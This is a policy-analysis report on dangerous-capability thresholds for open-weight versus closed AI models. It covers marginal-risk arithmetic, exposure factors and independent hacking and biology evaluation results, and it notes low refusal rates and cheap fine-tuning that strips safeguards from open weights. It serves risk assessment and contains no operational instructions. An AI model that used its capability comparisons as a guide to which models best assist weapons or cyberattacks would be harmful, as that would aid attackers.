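By using o3 without refusals as its baseline, OpenAI in effect assumed that an attacker can already get everything o3 knows. That was fairly reasonable for o3, because OpenAI had not given it the protections it uses for High models. A developer who assumed the same about Claude Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent would be treating their safeguards as if they had no effect, and would greatly understate the risk its own release adds.

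The expected-harm formula of Anterola and colleagues makes the point precisely. They multiply the product of attempts (*N*), chance of success (*P*) and harm per success (*h*) by an exposure factor, *s*, which depends on how people get access to the model:

expected harm = *s* × *N* × *P* × *h*.

The factor is 1 for a model that anyone can use through a public service. It is lower if the developer admits only vetted users. It can be higher than 1 for open weights, which people can modify freely and build into automated tools.

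Take two models with identical scores and suppose, with made-up numbers, that *N* × *P* × *h* is 100 units of harm a year for each. The first is closed and only vetted users can reach it, with an exposure factor of 0.05. The second is open, with a factor of 1.5. Their expected harms are

0.05 × 100 = 5 and 1.5 × 100 = 150.

The open model is 30 times as risky as the closed one, although the two are equally capable. Tse and colleagues use this reasoning to recommend a lower bar for open weights.

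The example also shows when the marginal argument succeeds. Releasing the first open model of its kind can add as much as 145 units a year, but if another company then publishes an equally capable and convenient model, the second release adds close to zero because attackers gain almost nothing from it. Two equally dangerous models can therefore get opposite verdicts, depending on which was published first.

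Exposure factors are hard to estimate. Anterola and colleagues chose theirs by judgement and say that the evidence for them is the weakest part of their cyber model. On their figures, the developer of a model like Claude Mythos Preview would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of a public service's level to keep the added cyber harm under a billion dollars a year. They offer this number as a target for auditors to test, and don't claim that any company's access controls achieve it. A different factor could change whether vetted access stays under the billion-dollar limit. But open weights would exceed the limit even with a factor of 1, because the model would already exceed it as a public service.

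### A fixed threshold and a moving baseline

OpenAI defines High capability by comparing a model with the tools available in 2021. In its argument about added risk, it compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models available in August 2025. A model could therefore count as High under the first comparison but add little risk under the second.

Suppose a novice with the tools of 2021 has a 0.10% chance of completing some dangerous project, and that OpenAI counted a tripling of this chance as meaningful help. (It has published no such figure.) The best open-weight model raises the chance to 0.28%. A new model raises it to 0.30%. Measured from 2021 the new model has tripled the chance and is High. Measured from the model that people can already download, it adds about 7%:

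0.30 / 0.10 = 3, but 0.30 / 0.28 ≈ 1.07.

Both calculations are valid. The first measures how much help the new model gives, and the second how much its release would change. OpenAI's threshold depends on the first, so a small marginal effect can't settle whether an open-weight model has crossed it.

OpenAI avoided a conflict with gpt-oss because it assessed the model against both the fixed and the moving baseline, and both results were reassuring. The hard case is a model that is High by the fixed baseline but adds little risk by the moving one. A developer that considers only added risk would release it. Anterola and colleagues worry about the incentives this creates between companies, and note that OpenAI already takes other developers' behaviour into account by considering marginal risk. If one developer releases a dangerous model without safeguards, the next such release adds less risk,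 and a more careful company finds it harder to justify holding back.

### How small additions build up

A series of releases can raise the total risk a great deal even if each one adds little. If five successive releases each raise the risk from open-weight models by 5%, the total is

1.05⁵ ≈ 1.28

times what it was, a rise of about 28%. After 15 such releases it has more than doubled. Every developer in the series could truthfully say that its own model had added only 5%.

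Tests would probably miss a 5% improvement. The biology version of gpt-oss scored 28.2% on the published-protocol test. A model that did 5% better would score 29.6%, and some of OpenAI's tests have margins of error several points wide. Each developer would report that its model did about as well as the previous one. But nine successive improvements of this size would raise the score to about 44%, above the median expert's 42%.

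OpenAI had used this reasoning to explain why it treated ChatGPT agent as High even though the model was only slightly better than its predecessors. Wallace and colleagues also apply it to open weights, warning that a series of releases could push open-weight models to High or Critical without any clear jump. They recommend that developers consider absolute risk alongside marginal risk. They add that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continues at a similar pace.

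A supporter of the marginal view can reply that this changes nothing for the developer of the fifth model, because the first four are already public and withholding the fifth would prevent only the last 5%. That is correct for the single decision. But all five developers can reason this way, and the 28% results when they do.

The usual remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. Developers could agree, for example, that open-weight models must never raise the risk more than 20% above its level on a chosen date. If each release raises the risk by 5% over the level before it, the first three bring the total rise to about 16%, and a fourth would bring it to about 22%. The fourth developer would then have to withhold its model, even though the model would raise the risk by the same percentage as each of the others did. That developer could fairly complain that it was being restricted because of its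 competitors' releases. Such a cap also requires estimating total risk, which is much harder than comparing two models' scores.

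## How close open models have come in independent tests

Independent testers have compared the scores of open and closed models many times since late 2025, which is easier than estimating total risk. Most put the best open-weight models about four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Their tests mainly cover science, mathematics, coding and hacking, and few cover dangerous biology, where the dispute over thresholds began.

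The three-step argument requires an open-weight model to match a particular reference model, not the newest closed models. An open-weight model that trails the leaders of mid-2026 by half a year could still be well ahead of Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, which came out about a year earlier.

### General ability

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the month of its release. It compared the model with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and four open-weight models on eight benchmarks. Some of the scores, in per cent, were:

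| Test | Kimi K2 Thinking | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 83.8 | 78.8 | 86.9 |
| Problems from a mathematics tournament | 93.1 | 82.2 | 91.8 |
| Fixing faults in real software | 56.2 | 66.7 | 63.0 |
| Exploiting known security flaws | 50.5 | 66.7 | 65.6 |
| Hacking puzzles | 40.0 | 46.9 | 73.5 |

Six months after Anthropic put Opus 4 under ASL-3, anyone could download a model that beat it in science and mathematics but was clearly worse at software work and at exploiting security flaws. None of the eight benchmarks tested dangerous biology, so the results don't show whether the open model would be better or worse than Opus 4 in that area.

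In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. DeepSeek's own benchmark results had suggested a gap of only two months, with V4 Pro roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. CAISI had committed in advance to its list of tests, which included two that developers could not easily have trained for. In one of these, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 60%. On public graduate-level science questions, the two models scored 90% and 91%.

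To combine the results into one number, CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

CAISI scored V4 Pro at 800, Opus 4.6 at 999 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260 on an ability scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would therefore succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

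This formula gives each model a single ability, θ, so two models with the same θ have the same predicted chance of success on every task, whether it is a geometry problem or an attack on a server. Inferring biological ability from an overall score relies on the same assumption, and CAISI's results for separate subjects show that it can be badly wrong.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, then six months old, and its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, then four months old. GLM-5.2 was slightly closer to the leaders in hacking than overall. The individual scores, again in per cent, vary more.

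| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Science olympiad questions | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| Rewriting programs (private test) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Developing exploits | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

On the graduate science questions, GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.8 within the margin of error, but all four models score above 90%, so the test can barely distinguish them. In exploit development, where there is plenty of room for differences to show, GLM-5.2 scores just over half as much as Opus 4.8.

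Other estimates of the general gap are shorter. According to *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026), Epoch AI put the gap since January 2026 at about four months. Epoch counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the earlier leader in at least 5% of resampled versions of the results. A model that is probably weaker can pass this test, which makes the gap look shorter. Epoch also noted that closed developers hold back some of their strongest models. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports the same figure from Mozilla.

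### Hacking

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the gap between open and closed models in hacking most carefully. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier closed models on 70 short tasks. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical job and little security knowledge, such as a data analyst, and the eight hardest require more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at all four levels of difficulty, and V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5.

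AISI also ran both models ten times on the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5. V4 Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models even when new. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short tasks, partly because a model that stalls may lack the hacking skill for the next step or may be bad at keeping a long project going.

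AISI estimated from these results that the gap was four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to draw out their full ability. It also warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities, so its figure should not be read as the gap in biology.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, caused more alarm, and Axios headlined its report *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Alexander Barry of Epoch AI, later measured a longer lag than that headline suggests. It ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on Epoch's index of hacking ability, at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

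| Tester | Open-weight model | Subject | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
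| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking index | 6 to 7 months |

OpenAI first labelled a model High for hacking around January or February 2026, six or seven months before GLM-5.3 appeared in August. An open-weight model can therefore trail the leaders by half a year and still roughly match a model that its developer considered dangerous enough to safeguard.

### Kimi K3 and the gap between general and dangerous ability

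Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 did well on general tests. Scientific American called it a top-tier model when it came out in July 2026, and it still compared respectably with closed models released later. It scored 44 on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, according to Schock (2026), in *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle*.

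The British and American institutes tested K3's hacking together, shortly before Moonshot AI published the weights. They used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent security flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, a model has to build the most powerful attack it can, and it earns credit for each milestone on the way. The highest milestone is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) also ran the 32-step network attack, with these results:

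| Measure | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score in exploit development | 32% | 76% on average |
| Flaws turned into arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network takeovers | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the exact scores in the first row as 32.2 and 76.2. K3 scored about three-quarters as high as Opus 5.5 on the general index, but less than half as high as the leading models in exploit development. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but anyone judging by the general score alone would have badly overestimated K3's ability to build exploits.

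Refusals don't explain the difference, because the testers had turned off the closed models' outer safeguards and K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Any remaining refusals by the closed models would have lowered their scores, making the measured gap smaller than the true one.

In *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the education company DeepLearning.AI cited K3's failure to run code on any target as a sign that concern about open-weight hacking may be exaggerated. It contrasted this result with a warning from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who had linked to GLM-5.3's launch page. But K3's result is weak evidence about GLM-5.3, which a different company trained and which Barry's index ranks above every other open-weight model.

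K3 was far behind the leaders of July 2026, but on this test it did better than GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI had labelled High. K3 averaged 17 steps in the network attack, and GPT-5.3 Codex averaged about 11. K3's one complete takeover would also put it over the common floor that Anterola and colleagues propose. The network was an easy target, however, with no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route to the end that the designers had built in.

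The security company Irregular got a similarly mixed result when it ran K3 on its own machines. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 is the first open-weight model with a confirmed solution on CyScenarioBench, a set of long, multi-stage attacks. No publicly tested model had solved any of these by the end of 2025, and closed models first did so in early 2026. On a harder set, which requires finding new flaws in real software, K3 made progress but solved none of the tasks.

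The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers one explanation for the uneven profile. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, had accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable, which means training its own model on Fable's answers. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests about cyber attacks, so those answers would contain few good examples of hacking. The accusation is unproven, but if it is right, K3 might also be weak in dangerous biology, because Anthropic blocks much of that material too. However, a model can also learn biology from published papers, so only a biology test could show whether K3 is weak there.

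General scores are an even worse guide for K3's successor. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 55 on the general index and ranks above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates Critical in hacking. Applying the three-step argument to the index would mean rating K3.1 Pro Critical too, even though Moonshot AI removed data on cyber attacks from its training. That filtering doesn't prove the model is safe, and Franzen lists software security among its strengths.

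### What independent tests show about biology

The strongest evidence that an open-weight model has matched a safeguarded closed one in biology is a study of Kimi K2.5. Researchers from the Anthropic Fellows Program, Brown University, the AI safety organisation Constellation and other institutions submitted it on 3 April 2026. According to Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, they compared K2.5 with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2. Their tests covered hacking, political censorship, alignment, and misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

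In independent tests, K2.5 had dual-use abilities (useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes) similar to those of GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5, and it refused far fewer weapons-related requests. The testers concluded that it might help malicious people create weapons. Anthropic was treating Opus 4.5 as above its lower biology threshold, so these results come close to the evidence required for the three-step argument.

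The result also implies a very short gap, because Moonshot AI released K2.5 in January 2026, about two months after Opus 4.5 and one month after GPT-5.2. Other testers found lags of four to eight months in subjects that are easier to measure. K2.5 may have been unusually good at biology, or the comparison may have overstated its ability.

Results from SecureBio give some reason to doubt that open-weight models match the best closed ones. In April 2026 SecureBio compared a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 with leading closed and open-weight models on four sets of biology questions. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, more than any other model SecureBio had tested. On the other three sets, a few models did better on the questions they answered, but all were closed.

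One of these sets, World Class Bio, tests knowledge that only a handful of experts have. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% and GPT-5.2 scored 56.2%. Only closed OpenAI models beat GPT-5.5, so every open-weight model in the comparison scored about three points or more below GPT-5.2. If K2.5 was one of them, SecureBio ranks it lower on this set than the April study suggests by calling it "similar".

The two findings may still be compatible. GPT-5.2 refused about 16% of the World Class Bio questions, and SecureBio's 56.2% leaves those out. If a tester counted them as wrong, GPT-5.2's score would be

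0.84 × 56.2% ≈ 47%.

An open-weight model that answered every question and scored 50% would beat GPT-5.2 by three points under one method of scoring refusals and trail it by six under the other. A claim that two models have "similar" ability in biology therefore means little unless we know which method the tester used.

SecureBio also publishes a dashboard of its scores for models from nine companies. It tested them all with identical configurations, so these scores are better for comparing models than scores from different developers' reports. The closed models on the dashboard keep improving. In November 2026, SecureBio measured about 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra on the Virology Capabilities Test, so an open-weight model that reached GPT-5.5's 52% today would match a model from April, but not the current leaders.

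The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not complete the hacking test on it, so that part of the comparison is weak. OpenAI had treated its main reasoning models as High in biology since August 2025, so if SaferAI's estimate is right, GLM-5.2 probably matches some closed model that already had that label.

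CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than American models did. The test measured only willingness and detail, so a confident but wrong protocol could score well. The result therefore doesn't show how close GLM-5.2 is to those models in biological capability.

The published biology results for Kimi K3 are limited. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a microbial genomics researcher and a colleague, the molecular biologist Joshua Quick, gave several models the same question about a harmless laboratory method. Quick graded Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 85% and Claude Opus 5 at 75%, while Opus 5.5 refused to answer. But K3 scored 85% at its maximum effort setting, and Opus 5 ran at "high". K3 also scored 75% at its own "high" setting. One question graded by one person can't establish parity between the models.

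The testing company Vals AI ran a larger set of biology research tasks and counted 56 failed attempts each for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, 74 for Kimi K3, 78 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 87 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. If every model made the same number of attempts, K3 was clearly behind the two leaders and about level with GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals count as failures here too, so these figures may understate the closed models' ability. The tasks concern ordinary research, so success at them is only indirect evidence of ability in dangerous work.

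For several of the newest models even this much is missing.

| Open-weight model | Independent evidence on biology |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | SecureBio's tests for OpenAI's study of misuse after release |
| Kimi K2.5 | The April 2026 study: similar to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | SaferAI: a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Kimi K3 | Ordinary research tasks only |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General science, and one ordinary laboratory question |
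| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Ordinary research tasks only |
| GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, newest Qwen models | No published assessment found |

The models in the last row include the strongest open-weight releases of 2026. Any claim that one of them matches Claude Opus 4 or GPT-6 Astra in dangerous biology is therefore extrapolated from other subjects or older models. The extrapolation is plausible for Opus 4, because that model is more than a year older and other open-weight models already seem close to its successors. The extrapolation is much weaker for the closed models of autumn 2026.

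### What makes a comparison unfair

Most mistakes in a comparison push the result in a known direction. The table assumes that the closed model is really the stronger one.

| Flaw | How the gap looks |
|---|---|
| The tester counts the closed model's refusals as wrong answers | Too small |
| The tester leaves out refused questions, and these were the hardest | Too large |
| The open-weight model gets less computing time or worse tools | Too large |
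| The closed model gets less computing time or worse tools | Too small |
| A bare open-weight model faces a product with a browser and terminal | Too large |
| The open-weight model's developer trained for the benchmark or chose it | Too small |
| Both models are near the top of the scale | Too small |
| Nobody retrains the open-weight model as an attacker could | Too large |

Refusals can greatly distort a model's score. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of SecureBio's questions on human pathogens and GPT-5.4 refused 35%, but both beat GPT-5.5 on the questions they answered. Leaving out refused questions is fairer than counting them as wrong, though it can make the score too high. Suppose a closed model would score 60% if it answered every question, getting 48 of 60 easy ones and 12 of 40 hard ones right. If it refuses 30 of the hard questions and gets 3 of the other 10 right, it scores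 51% when refusals count as wrong and about 73% when they are left out.

Some refusals are only partial. The pre-release GPT-5.5 fully or partly refused in 23% of attempts at a task about evading DNA order screening, but it usually still submitted a partly correct answer in those attempts. Scoring them as zero underestimates what a user could get from the model.

The best solution is to test a version of the closed model without safeguards, which only its developer can provide. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI gave SecureBio several variants of the same underlying model. The variants with the full public safeguards refused every request in a test of screening evasion, while the variant without safeguards refused none and scored 69.8%. An outsider with access only to the public product could not have measured the model's ability at this task. CAISI had less access when it tested GLM-5.2 against closed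 models. It could switch off the closed models' outer safeguards, but the models still had their refusal training.

AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, but token prices differ. At advertised prices, a full run of the network attack costs about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so $85 would pay for 71 runs with V4 Pro. For an attacker with a fixed budget, the open-weight models may therefore be closer to the closed ones than an equal-token test suggests. However, extra runs help only if some succeed, and V4 Pro usually stalled well before the end.

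A fair comparison requires the same tools, as ChatGPT agent's advantage over o3 in long searches showed, and the same settings. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested a hosted K3 with reasoning and the provider's filter on, and the published weights with both off. In the second set-up, the lack of reasoning could make K3 show less knowledge of a dangerous subject, while the lack of a filter could make it reveal more. To separate the two effects, a tester has to change one setting at a time.

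Training for a benchmark raises a model's score more than its underlying ability. Developers can also make a model look more capable than it is by reporting only the tests it does well on, which may be one reason DeepSeek's figures implied a two-month gap and CAISI's implied an eight-month gap. Private tests prevent most of this, though outsiders can't check the questions. Closed models need to be tested the same way, because their developers also have reasons to train for well-known benchmarks.

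Even scores from the same tester on the same benchmark may not be comparable. CAISI's report of 8 July 2026 gives GLM-5.2 21.4% on ExploitBench, while the joint assessment of Kimi K3 two weeks later gives GLM-5.2 24%. This difference is small compared with K3's gap to the leaders, but it is about a third of K3's lead over GLM-5.2. Comparisons should therefore use scores from one round of testing.

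Finally, testers should give the open-weight model the further training that an attacker could afford. In the Kimi K2.5 study, researchers fine-tuned the model with less than $500 of computing, so cost does not justify omitting this step. None of the government tests of Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4 Pro included it, so their results are closer to a lower limit on what a determined user could get from the weights.

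## Whether equal biology scores mean equal danger

A danger threshold concerns how much a person can do with a model's help, but most published biology scores measure only how well the model answers questions by itself. One model could therefore be more dangerous than another with the same score if it helps more with work the test doesn't cover.

### What the tests measure

Marshall and colleagues sort biology evaluations into four kinds. The last column of the table shows what a good result leaves open.

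| Kind of test | Typical task | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Answer a written question | Whether the model can apply the knowledge to a real problem |
| Applied ability | Find the fault in an experiment, or design something on a computer | Whether a beginner would know what to ask, and could carry out the answer by hand |
| Refusal | Decline dangerous requests and answer harmless ones | How much the model knows, and whether its refusals survive further training |
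| Trials with people | Attempt a task with or without a model | Whether the result holds for other people, other tasks and newer models |

Of the biology tests, knowledge questions resemble laboratory work the least. Epoch AI reviewed company tests in June 2025 and found that one widely used set of questions on hazardous knowledge often resembled a science quiz. Its designers intended it partly for research on making models forget such material.

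Troubleshooting questions are more practical, though some are artificial. In one common set, models must find errors that were inserted into published laboratory protocols. Epoch AI doubted that real mistakes look like these and pointed out that an attacker could read the correct protocol instead.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test was designed to avoid these weaknesses. Its questions are about experiments that have gone wrong, and they draw on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down. Many include an image. The version SecureBio used in April 2026 had 322 questions about methods that could serve good or bad purposes, and it left out openly hazardous material.

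Each question in the test's multiple-response format lists four to ten statements, and a test-taker gets credit only for choosing every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% in April, higher than any expert who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% for a newer model, which OpenAI released to a limited group in June.

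Strict scoring makes the gap between models and experts look larger than it is. Suppose a question has six statements and a test-taker has an independent probability *q* of judging each one correctly. The chance of full credit is *q*⁶. With *q* = 0.78 this is about 0.23, close to the experts' average, and with *q* = 0.90 it is about 0.53, close to GPT-5.5's score. In this example the score more than doubles while the share of correct judgements rises only from 78% to 90%, so the higher score does not show that the model is more than twice as useful as a virologist.

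Scores from different versions of the test aren't directly comparable either. The July 2026 release has 279 questions, of which only 107 can be answered without an image. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the company's first open-weight model, uses those 107 and gives an expert average of 21.1%. A 52% on this subset isn't equivalent to GPT-5.5's 52% on the full test.

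### Why a saturated test can't tell two models apart

A test is saturated when the leading models score so close to the maximum that a better model could barely score higher. A SecureBio evaluator described many biology tests as "pretty much saturated" in the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*.

Suppose one model has ten times another's odds of answering any question correctly. If the weaker model gets a question right half the time, the stronger one gets it right 91% of the time, which is 41 percentage points more. But if the weaker model gets a question right 98% of the time, the stronger one gets it right 99.8% of the time. On a test of 100 such easy questions, the stronger model would average fewer than two more correct answers, and a few lucky guesses or badly worded questions could hide that difference.

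Reflection AI tested 13 open-weight models on a computer task in which a model plans how to divide a DNA sequence into pieces. The test used ten target sequences. Three models passed every completed attempt, and 11 of the 13 solved all ten targets at least once. The three perfect scores don't show whether those models are equally good at harder versions of the task.

The Virology Capabilities Test still has room at the top, so a tie on it means more. But it covers only one part of biology. Reflection AI gave the same set of tests to its own model, Beam, and to Kimi K3:

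| Test | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, questions without images | 52.0% | 50.5% |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 61.0% | 60.0% |
| General molecular biology | 48.5% | 59.3% |
| Rare expert knowledge | 37.9% | 47.9% |
| Evading the screening of DNA orders | 27.9% | 46.2% |

The models look equal in the first two rows, but Kimi K3 leads by 10 to 18 points on the other three tests. Averages can also understate what a persistent user might get. On the screening task, Beam's best result out of three attempts averaged 51.6%, nearly double its usual score. To benefit, a user would have to recognise the best attempt, which an expert could do more easily than a beginner.

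### A chain of stages

Making a weapon takes several stages, and failure at any necessary stage stops the project. Let *p*₁ to *p*₅ be the chances of getting through five stages, each one assuming that the earlier stages went well. The chance of overall success is then

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅.

Suppose the first two stages are about finding and understanding information, and the other three are hands-on work. A novice without AI has a chance of 0.5 at each information stage and 0.1 at each hands-on stage. These numbers are invented, and Anterola and colleagues found the evidence in biology too thin to replace them with real ones. The result is

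0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00025,

or one success in 4,000 attempts. A model that is very good at answering questions raises the first two chances to 0.9:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00081.

This is 3.2 times the earlier figure, but still only about one success in 1,200 attempts. Even perfect information would raise the chance to just one in 1,000, because the hands-on stages limit it. Once a model gives good answers, improving them further helps this novice little.

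Whether the model has crossed a threshold depends on how the threshold is written. The model is well over a limit that forbids doubling a novice's chance of success, but it adds 0.56 successes per thousand attempts, which is under a limit of one per thousand. OpenAI's definition of High, which is based on meaningful help, is closer to the first kind of limit, and Google's, which is based on added expected harm, is closer to the second.

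A small absolute rise can still matter if the harm is large enough. With 20 attempts a year, the model in the example adds 0.0112 successes a year, or about one every 90 years. If each success killed a million people, the model would add an average of 11,200 deaths a year.

The two kinds of threshold also give conflicting results for skilled users, but in the opposite direction. Suppose a trained biologist has a 0.8 chance of success at every stage, and the model raises only the information stages, to 0.9. The overall chance rises from about 0.33 to 0.41. This relative gain of 27% is too small to break a rule against doubling, but the absolute gain is about 155 times the novice's.

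Now take two models that both raise a novice's information stages to 0.9 and so do equally well on written questions. One gives no useful help at the bench. The other looks at photographs of failed experiments and explains what to change, which raises each hands-on chance from 0.1 to 0.2. With the second model, the novice's overall chance is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00648,

eight times as high as with the first. The Virology Capabilities Test might pick up some of this difference through its images. A test of textbook knowledge would miss it completely.

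The low totals in these examples depend on there being only one way through each stage. If a stage has two independent ways through, with chances *a* and *b*, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

Anterola and colleagues use this formula for hacking, where an attacker may get in either by deceiving an employee or by exploiting a software flaw. In the biology example, if the user had a second method for each hands-on stage, also with a 0.1 chance of working, the chance of completing each of those stages would rise to 0.19. The overall chance with the first model would go from 0.00081 to about 0.0056, almost seven times as high. A model could therefore add a lot of danger by suggesting a method the user hadn't thought of, even if it didn't improve the user's manual skill.

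Repeated attempts have a similar effect when a failed attempt is only a minor setback. The stages may also be linked, since someone who gets through one hands-on stage is probably more skilled than average and more likely to get through the next. If such a person has a 0.4 chance at each of the last two stages, the overall chance is about 0.013, 16 times the original estimate.

*Who Should We Fear More* models biological risk as a chain of independent steps and finds that an attack is most likely to come from someone with a lot of resources, even though people with few resources are far more numerous. As the number of necessary steps falls, people with few resources quickly become the more likely source. By this reasoning, a model that removes a whole step is more worrying than one that makes an existing step slightly easier.

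### Trials of planning

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published an early trial in 2024. Its 36 participants, including experts and novices, planned a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and one of two language models. Plans made with one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only plans, and plans made with the other scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The participants used ordinary public versions of the models, whose refusals hindered them, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

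Anthropic later ran trials in which people with expert training wrote laboratory protocols. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those with only the internet, and with Claude Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97. In a 2026 trial of 33 PhD-level biologists, the average score was 0.64 with a model and 0.37 without, a ratio of about 1.7. The difference was statistically significant, but the graders did not consider even the best protocol fully workable. The ratio also depends on how well the control group does, as in the planning trial of Claude Opus 4, so the lower ratio in 2026 doesn't show that newer models help less.

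Reflection AI compared Beam with Kimi K3 in a planning trial with novices. Ten people used each model, and none had a science background or more than an undergraduate education. They had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus, with help only from their assigned model. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten K3 users scored zero. The average score was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for K3, but one K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total points.

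Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers novices material help. The trial can't establish that, because it had no comparison group working without a model. It was also too small to find rare successes reliably. If one user in 20 could do well with a model, a group of ten would include no such person 60% of the time. And the task was so hard that nearly everyone scored zero, which hides any difference between the models for most users.

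### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology tasks that need only a computer. Ten people without a science background answered written questions over two months, sometimes with language models and sometimes without. Another 47, who had a science or engineering background and could program, did longer tasks either with models or without them. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

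The models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The headline figure of 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) appears to be an odds ratio, since the accuracies differ by a factor of about 3.4. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without a model and 27.7% with one, while experts scored 22.2%.

This does not mean that the novices had become better virologists than the experts. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not ask colleagues. The novices may often have submitted a model's answer without understanding it, and models alone frequently outscored them. The virology result also comes from just ten people, although each answered many questions.

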